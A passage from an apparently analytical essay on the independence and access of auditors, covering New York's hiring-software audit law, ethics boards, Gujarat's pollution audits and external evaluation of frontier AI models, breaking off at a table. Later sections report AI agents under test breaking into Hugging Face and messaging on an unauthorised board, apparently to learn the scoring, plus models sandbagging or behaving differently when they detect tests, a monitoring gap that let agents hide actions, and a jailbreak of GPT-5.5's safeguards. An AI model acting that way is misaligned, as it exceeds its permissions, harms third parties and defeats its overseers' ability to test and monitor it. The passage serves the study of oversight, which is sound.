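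If a tool selects 45 of 100 known members of a group, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.9. If 50 more applicants are of unknown race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case because it assigns every unknown applicant to a single group. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure was 28%.

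### Two reviews of the same firms

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

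The department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found minimal non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm, gives the department's count as one. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

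The Comptroller's review gives a rare measure of how much a lax check can miss. If most of the 17 potential violations it counted are real, the department missed nearly all the problems in a group of companies that had at least published something. But the department has not confirmed the violations, and one company may account for several of them. Neither review covered the many employers that had published nothing.

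The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to the same blog post. When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's helpline, most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, applicants would have had trouble complaining, because they seldom know whether software scored them or whether the law covers it.

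Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

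### How the audited firm keeps control

| Case | Standard | Access | Independence | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Broad principles | Not specified | Google chose members and could disband it | Google planned a summary | None |
| Axon's board | Broad values | Early view of many products | Outside experts, paid by Axon | Annual reports | None beyond resignation |
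| OpenAI's board | Broad mission | Disputed | Strong on paper | Directors gave few details | Dismissal, reversed within days |
| HireVue's audit | Four-fifths rule; none for scope | Interviews and documents | HireVue hired the auditor | HireVue released the report | None |
| Local Law 144 | Required statistics, no pass mark | Law leaves it to the auditor | Required, but the employer hires the auditor | Employer posts its own summary | Fines, rarely imposed |

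A firm that sets the scope of an audit can improve its result without falsifying anything, by choosing the product, the period and the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144 allows an audit to exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, if this is disclosed. The law also lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even an auditor who wants to be strict may be unable to examine the software properly, because most employers lease their tools from vendors and cannot open them for inspection.

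A company has even more control if it can decide whether the rule applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not cover them. Some were probably right, but nobody had checked. A frontier developer has similar discretion if it alone decides whether a new model has reached a threshold in its safety framework. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that it covers any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

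Employers also decide whether to publish a bad result. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began searching, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. This evidence is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it. The possibility makes a clean report weaker evidence, just as commissioning several reviews and releasing only the best would.

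Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one was enough to put it in the 53%, so this finding conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to.

An employer with a bad result may well find it cheaper to break the audit law than to obey it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the employer sees a 1% chance of receiving that maximum, the expected cost of not publishing is $5,475. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to private litigants and to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. That agency's first settlement over biased hiring software was for $365,000, so even a 2% chance of a similar settlement has a higher expected cost, $7,300. These probabilities are illustrative, but in 2025 Gerchick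 and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and the Comptroller's office found that such actions had been rare.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to make a company or product seem to have passed serious scrutiny. It can do more harm than no audit if it leads people to drop a better check. Suppose a hospital plans to test a hiring tool on its own past applicants, but cancels the test when the vendor produces a clean audit. If nearly any tool would have passed that audit, the hospital has learned almost nothing and has lost its best chance of finding a fault.

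Readers can easily overestimate what these audits show. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm recorded a failure.

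The same thing can happen inside a company. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on an ethics board to assess risks, they may do less thorough assessments themselves. This is especially dangerous when the board only has time for a quick check and the teams believe it is examining their work in depth.

The evidence that weak audits displace stronger ones is still mostly indirect, because none of these studies examined what buyers or regulators would have done without an audit. Wright and colleagues also see some value in Local Law 144 despite its flaws, because it makes employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether applicants gained, since the people who replaced the software may be more biased, and no law requires employers to publish their impact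 ratios. A weak audit therefore seems worth having where it adds to other scrutiny and its readers know what it left out. ORCAA's report disclosed what it left out, but HireVue's publicity undid much of the benefit.

### What boards can do well

Ethics boards can still be useful despite the failures of Google's and Axon's, though they are better placed to advise than to certify. A board that sees a product at the planning stage can object while the product is still easy to change, as Axon's did over facial recognition. Schuett and colleagues give another example, the internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. They also suggest that a board could give whistleblowers a trusted contact and commission outside audits. They think a board should be an extra layer of protection, because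 most of its work supports or duplicates what others in the company already do.

Their advice on design addresses several of the weaknesses in these cases. A separate formation committee can choose the first members more carefully than Google did, and the board can then appoint their successors. The company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. It should fund the board indirectly, for example through a trust paid for several years ahead, so that executives cannot threaten to cut off the money. The board also needs the right to call its own emergency meetings, or it may have no chance to respond to a sudden announcement like Axon's.

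An external ethics board depends on what the company chooses to share, and managers may withhold important facts or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues recommend that members check management's account against other sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees, but a board that meets two or four times a year has little time for this. Full-time members could do it properly but would be expensive, and few people have the necessary expertise. An internal board gets more information, but senior management can disband it, and its members risk their careers when they object.

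Schuett and colleagues propose making the board a separate legal entity whose contract with the company makes its decisions binding. The contract could include penalties for ignoring a decision. The company could still physically go ahead with a release, but it would be liable for breaking the contract. Without such a contract, a board can still publish its decisions, and its members can threaten to resign.

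Researchers writing in 2023 knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overrule the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. The board had 22 members at the time, serving three-year terms renewable twice, and an annual budget of about $20 million. It applies Meta's published content rules, which are a fairly clear standard, and publishes its rulings, so outsiders can see whether Meta obeys.

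However, its rulings only decide whether particular posts stay up, and its recommendations on Meta's wider policies are advisory. Meta loses little when it is overruled on one post, but a developer whose frontier model is vetoed could lose a great deal of revenue and its lead over competitors. Schuett and colleagues expect that many companies would refuse to create a board with binding powers, and add that the law may limit how much authority a company can hand over.

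## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

HireVue chose and paid its own auditor, as employers do under New York's bias-audit law. It is hard to tell how much more lenient this made their audits, because nobody knows what a different auditor would have reported about the same firm. An experiment on industrial pollution in India provides much better evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

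Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original scheme, each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples they reported.

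The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left about half, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others they changed four things over the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
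- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

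Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to a sample of factories still under the old rules. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backcheckers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the backcheckers would have found the same cluster, so the auditors were apparently making numbers up.

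Across all pollutants, backcheckers found 56% of readings at these factories within the limit, while auditors reported nearly 85%. Under the new rules, the figures were about 62% and 67%, so the gap shrank by roughly 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. If auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit, these estimates imply that an auditor's pass raised the probability that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66% under the old rules, but from 62% to 92% under the new ones.

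Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their highest readings are capped.

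The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because factories responded to honest audits mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

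### What the package leaves open

Every factory under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work only in combination. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and still invent readings. If factories still choose their auditors, backchecks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment alone fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

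Two non-randomised comparisons hint at the effects of separate parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the treated factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a backcheck there, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Even the full package did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

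Some lessons from Gujarat may not carry over to AI. Unlike technicians, who can measure a pollutant in the same way, two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the answer depends on how they prompt it and what tools they give it. A bonus for matching a second evaluator might therefore reward guessing what the other would say. The auditors in Gujarat also seem to have fabricated data, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. If a developer's influence biases their work, the more likely result is a narrow scope or gentle wording, which repeating the measurement would not catch.

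The balance of power also differs. The factories were small or medium-sized, and the regulator could close one that submitted no audit. A frontier developer is far larger than any of its evaluators, and often no authority is ready to act on a bad result. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials have any discretion, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's case study gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then. Still, the scheme shows that a government can stop companies from choosing their auditors while still requiring them to pay for the audits.

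### Client-paid auditors in finance

In financial auditing, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

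In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. It decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The act therefore added monitoring similar to Gujarat's, but not the random assignment or the central fund.

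Koivula and Tlaie report that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways, but it also suggests that who pays can affect the result.

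Auditors' concern for their reputations can counter this bias, since a scandal can destroy an auditor, as the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a few large firms have long dominated American auditing and credit rating, and concern for their reputations did not prevent the Enron scandal or the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

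### Who evaluates AI developers

AI developers generally choose who evaluates them. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would pay for this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

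The pool of evaluators is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR there were a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thought anyone with the right expertise would probably have crossed paths with the developers' staff.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022 to set up what became METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a past job at a developer need not make an evaluator lenient. A future job may be a greater problem. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who later join a company they assessed, and about former employees who still hold shares in one.

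Evaluators differ in whether they take developers' money:

- METR says that it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees. It does use their models without paying for all the computing power.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, asks for-profit companies to cover its costs in some engagements and accepts no funding in others. It says that payment never depends on the results, and that it discloses in each public report whether it was paid.
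- Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict of interest.

METR looks the most independent of the three on payment alone, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

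Refusing a developer's money makes an evaluator only partly independent, because the developer can still withdraw access if it dislikes the findings. In Gujarat, the law required the factory to submit an audit, and under the experiment the factory could not replace the auditor. A non-profit that depends on a developer's invitation lacks these protections.

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. NPR reported that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days, although under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Audit fees in Gujarat were similarly too low to cover the measurements. An honest evaluator can report the shortfall, as SecureBio did, but its report will still omit any problems it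 had no time to find.

### Rules for evaluators that developers choose

That standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions for evaluators about their access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, says it meets the terms by choosing its own methods, controlling its own analysis and stating in its public report if its access was inadequate. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. METR and Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, have also begun to use the standard.

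The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. In this open letter of 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called on every frontier developer to bring evaluators inside and set five conditions for doing so:

- Evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
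- Developers should use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, access terms and findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
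- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own highly privileged staff.

The ban on other significant business addresses the problem Andersen had at Enron. If Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is significant, the arrangement between the two companies fails this condition. The ban on rewards tied to findings would stop a developer from making an auditor's payment depend on a favourable report, as factories could under the old rules in Gujarat.

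But the developer would still choose the evaluator. An evaluator on a flat fee may hope to be hired again for the next model, which can influence its report as much as a bonus would. The letter acknowledges this problem in its fourth condition, secure funding, but does not specify who would provide the money or for how long. A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel over a finding would help, though the evaluator would still wonder about renewal as the term ran out.

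Using several evaluators, as the letter requests, could provide something like a backcheck, but only if at least two of them examine the same risk. If one tests for biological threats and another for cyberattacks, neither can show that the other missed something.

The conditions also protect evaluators better than they protect the employees who talk to them. CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator with secure funding would still learn less from staff who are afraid to speak.

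### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit, rather than the individual developer, choose assessors and pay them from a fund that leading AI companies contribute to. Each company might give 0.05% of its investment in developing general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, move them between companies after a set period, and provide a protected way to report interference.

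This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, because a company could not dismiss its assessor or reward a favourable report. The fund could also pay assessors for the time the work requires, but they would have that time only if the developer made the model available early enough. The fund would therefore also need a binding agreement on access.

The source of the money is a bigger difference. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the factories could not threaten to withdraw it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, provide the first funding. If contributions stay voluntary, a few large contributors could together threaten the fund's budget, and its managers might avoid appointing the assessors those companies fear most. A compulsory levy would remove most of this leverage, but it needs a government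 willing to impose it.

### Rotation and insurance

Replacing auditors periodically is a simpler remedy, but the evidence from Gujarat is discouraging. Its old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors also had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. They still reported dirty factories as clean. Rotation did not remove their incentive to do so, because they still needed a reputation that would attract other factories.

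Rotation would probably do even less in AI if developers still chose their evaluators, because there are only a few developers and an evaluator that offended one might worry about losing work from the others. Each new evaluator must also learn how a company's systems and teams work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Rotation makes more sense within a common fund, where an evaluator's next assignment does not depend on pleasing a company.

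Insurers might make better buyers of audits, because they lose money when an auditor overlooks a danger that later leads to a claim. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and much else. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to AI companies that pass a credible assessment.

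An insurer that chose the auditor would have a reason to want accurate reports, like investors who pay for credit ratings. If it accepted any certificate the developer supplied, the developer could still shop for a lenient auditor. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked, but severe AI accidents may be too rare for them to learn much. A very large accident could also cost more than any insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie add that the law would have to make developers liable for the harm they cause, since an insurer has little reason to pay for inspections to prevent losses that its client would never have to cover.

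### Assignment by a public body

A government could appoint the auditor and charge the developer a fixed fee, as Gujarat now does with its factories. One objection is that officials may choose worse auditors than developers would, because a developer usually knows which specialists understand its systems, while a regulator may select whoever has the right certificate or submits the lowest bid. Gujarat's auditors seem to have had enough expertise, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when the rules changed. A lack of expertise could be a problem in AI, where even experienced evaluators are unsure how to test the newest systems.

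The other objection is that a regulator can be captured too. Its staff may hope to work for the companies they oversee, and the politicians in charge of it may want a national industry to grow quickly. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. An administration with that attitude could appoint lenient auditors and give their reports official authority, which might mislead the public more than an audit openly paid for by the developer. A government could also use an auditor to punish a company it disliked.

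Both objections are strongest against a regulator that picks auditors at its own discretion, which the Gujarat experiment did not test. The researchers drew auditors at random from certified firms that had volunteered. An AI regulator could similarly list the evaluators qualified to assess a given risk, remove those with ties to the developer, and draw one of the rest at random to serve for several years. Officials could still influence the result by deciding who belongs on the list, so the regulator should publish its criteria and its reasons for each exclusion. If only three or four evaluators qualified, the draw would offer little variety, but the developer still could not dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

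Even if evaluators were assigned at random, someone would still need to check their work. The regulator, or a common fund, could pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the evaluator which ones. If the results differed, it would be better to ask both teams to explain why than to cut the first team's pay, because an honest difference in method could be the cause. For claims about a company's procedures, the second team could reread a sample of the documents and interview notes. These checks would add to the cost and expose confidential material to more people, so they should probably start with the findings on which a release decision depends.

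## How much access does an auditor need?

Even an auditor whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss can judge only what the developer lets them examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, which only lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. They argued that rigorous audits also need white-box access, which covers a model's weights and internal computations, and what they called outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documents and internal test results.

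Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation company that has since sought deeper access to developers' models, so they had a professional interest in the conclusion. But most of the paper's argument is about what each kind of access technically allows, which other researchers can check.

### What a model's answers reveal

The least intrusive option is to test the public product, which anyone with an account can do. One harmful answer refutes a developer's claim that its safeguards block every request of that kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, and the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice.

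Finding no harmful answers proves much less. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. If the product failed once in 1,000 requests, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a product that handles a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times in that day. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

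Testing the public product also cannot show what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. If the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but be trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. An outsider sees the same refusal in each case. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

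To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs black-box access with the safeguards removed. The developer switches off the filters and, ideally, supplies a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. If that version writes a working exploit, the model is capable of it, but a failure is weaker evidence that the model is incapable, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Neither result shows whether the safeguards on the released product work, so the auditor has to test those separately.

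Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that such a model may underperform on tests of dangerous skills or behave more safely than it would elsewhere. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported signs of this awareness in 1–2% of cases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. When researchers removed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. A model may therefore behave well in a black-box test partly because it recognises the test.

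Developers can distort black-box tests too. A company that learns the questions in advance can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore also have information to keep secret.

### The final safeguards of GPT-5.5

Black-box access is of limited use if the auditor has the wrong version of the system. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public in 2026, although it was among the most capable models at cyberattacks. The company relied on safeguards that refused dangerous requests from anyone it had not vetted. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these safeguards and, in six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them across many kinds of forbidden request.

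AISI found that an earlier version of the safeguards could be broken. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was better.

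Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious users. It objected that nobody outside the company could verify this robustness, and that OpenAI had no obligation to act on AISI's findings. To check the fix, AISI needed a working copy of the system that OpenAI was about to release and enough time to attack it again, but not the model's weights or any internal documents.

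### Inside the model

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. It includes gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. An algorithm can use them to improve an attack step by step, while a black-box tester has to rely more on trial and error. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to a model with public weights, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models.

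An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. This can show whether a developer that claims to have removed a dangerous ability has only trained the model not to show it. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples often undoes safety training almost entirely. If the ability returns after so little training, the developer probably never removed it.

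The auditor can also study a model's internal computations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box tester can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, and may choose questions that fail to reveal the pandering. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal computations contain information about the user's political views. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

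Even complete access to a model cannot yet establish that it has no hidden harmful tendencies. Anthropic concluded, with only moderate confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that existing methods do not strongly support such claims. The methods it considers include capability tests and "auditing games", in which investigators look for a flaw deliberately planted in a model. Anthropic already had unrestricted access to its own model, so giving an outsider the same access would not have resolved the uncertainty without better methods.

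An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights, either by working at the developer's offices or by sending analyses to the developer's servers and receiving only the results. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box access". It needs careful design, because someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of results.

### Records, documents and staff

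An auditor with full access to a model's weights may still know very little about the company that trained it. In Casper and colleagues' classification, outside-the-box access lets an auditor check data, methods and source code, but white-box access does not. The kinds of access can therefore be only partly ranked from less to more extensive, and an auditor may need the more intrusive ones for some claims but not for others.

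Training records include the data, versions of the model saved during training, and logs of what the training rewarded. With the full data, an auditor can determine whether the developer tested the model on questions it had been trained on. The data can also reveal problems the developer missed. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor cannot determine from training records alone how safe the released product is, because that also depends on the filters and tools the developer adds later.

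Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But it argues that an outside evaluator can read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which gives the developer's claim some credibility without exposing the details. Evaluators can also build specialist skills by working with several developers, though only if such reviews become normal practice.

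An auditor can use internal documents, such as release checklists, incident reports and minutes, to settle claims about procedure, for example that a safety team's report reached the executive who approved a release. The auditor needs other evidence to determine whether the report was right, and even careful records may describe a process that staff routinely bypass.

Interviews can expose such a gap. If a policy tells engineers to report certain failures to a safety committee, and none of the engineers has heard of the committee, the auditor has learned something that the documents would not have shown. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But an engineer who believes that the monitoring software covers every internal system may be wrong, so someone still has to inspect the software.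 What employees say in interviews may also be hard to publish. Under Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use what employees say in its reports only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

### The Hugging Face incident

An audit can also come too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

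METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have often received models only shortly before public release. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, had already argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

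Apollo gives three reasons why late tests are inadequate. Severe harm can occur while a company uses a model internally, the risk depends on the company's controls as well as on the model, and the model may behave differently when it can detect a test. METR and Redwood Research found evidence for the second reason when OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and staff that summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who only queried the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

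Apollo is right about the timing, since a test at the end of development cannot prevent harm that has already happened. But an evaluator inside OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. The evaluator would have had to be watching the right test, understand what the agents were doing, and have either the authority to stop it or influence with someone who did. Apollo also had a commercial interest in recommending this kind of work, because it was preparing to do it. Tests of finished models are still useful for judging the risks of release, especially misuse by the public.

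Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what an earlier audit would have to establish. It concerns one particular danger, that a model might secretly undermine its developer's attempts to control it, and it divides the developer's case into four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour. An auditor would need the training records to check this.
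- Strong tests find no tendency towards it, which calls for access to the model, preferably white-box.
- The model never attempted it during internal use. The evidence is in the company's own activity logs.
- The developer would notice reasoning that led to it. An auditor would have to examine the monitoring system and the model's written reasoning.

A single log entry could disprove the third claim, but clean logs are convincing only if the monitoring covered all the company's internal use, and METR and Redwood's finding gives some reason to doubt that it did.

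### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a model passed an audit needs to know which of these kinds of access the auditor had. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to convey this in a single label. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below, so the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Scope | Main access | Duration | Taken on trust | Readiness (authors' estimate, January 2026) |
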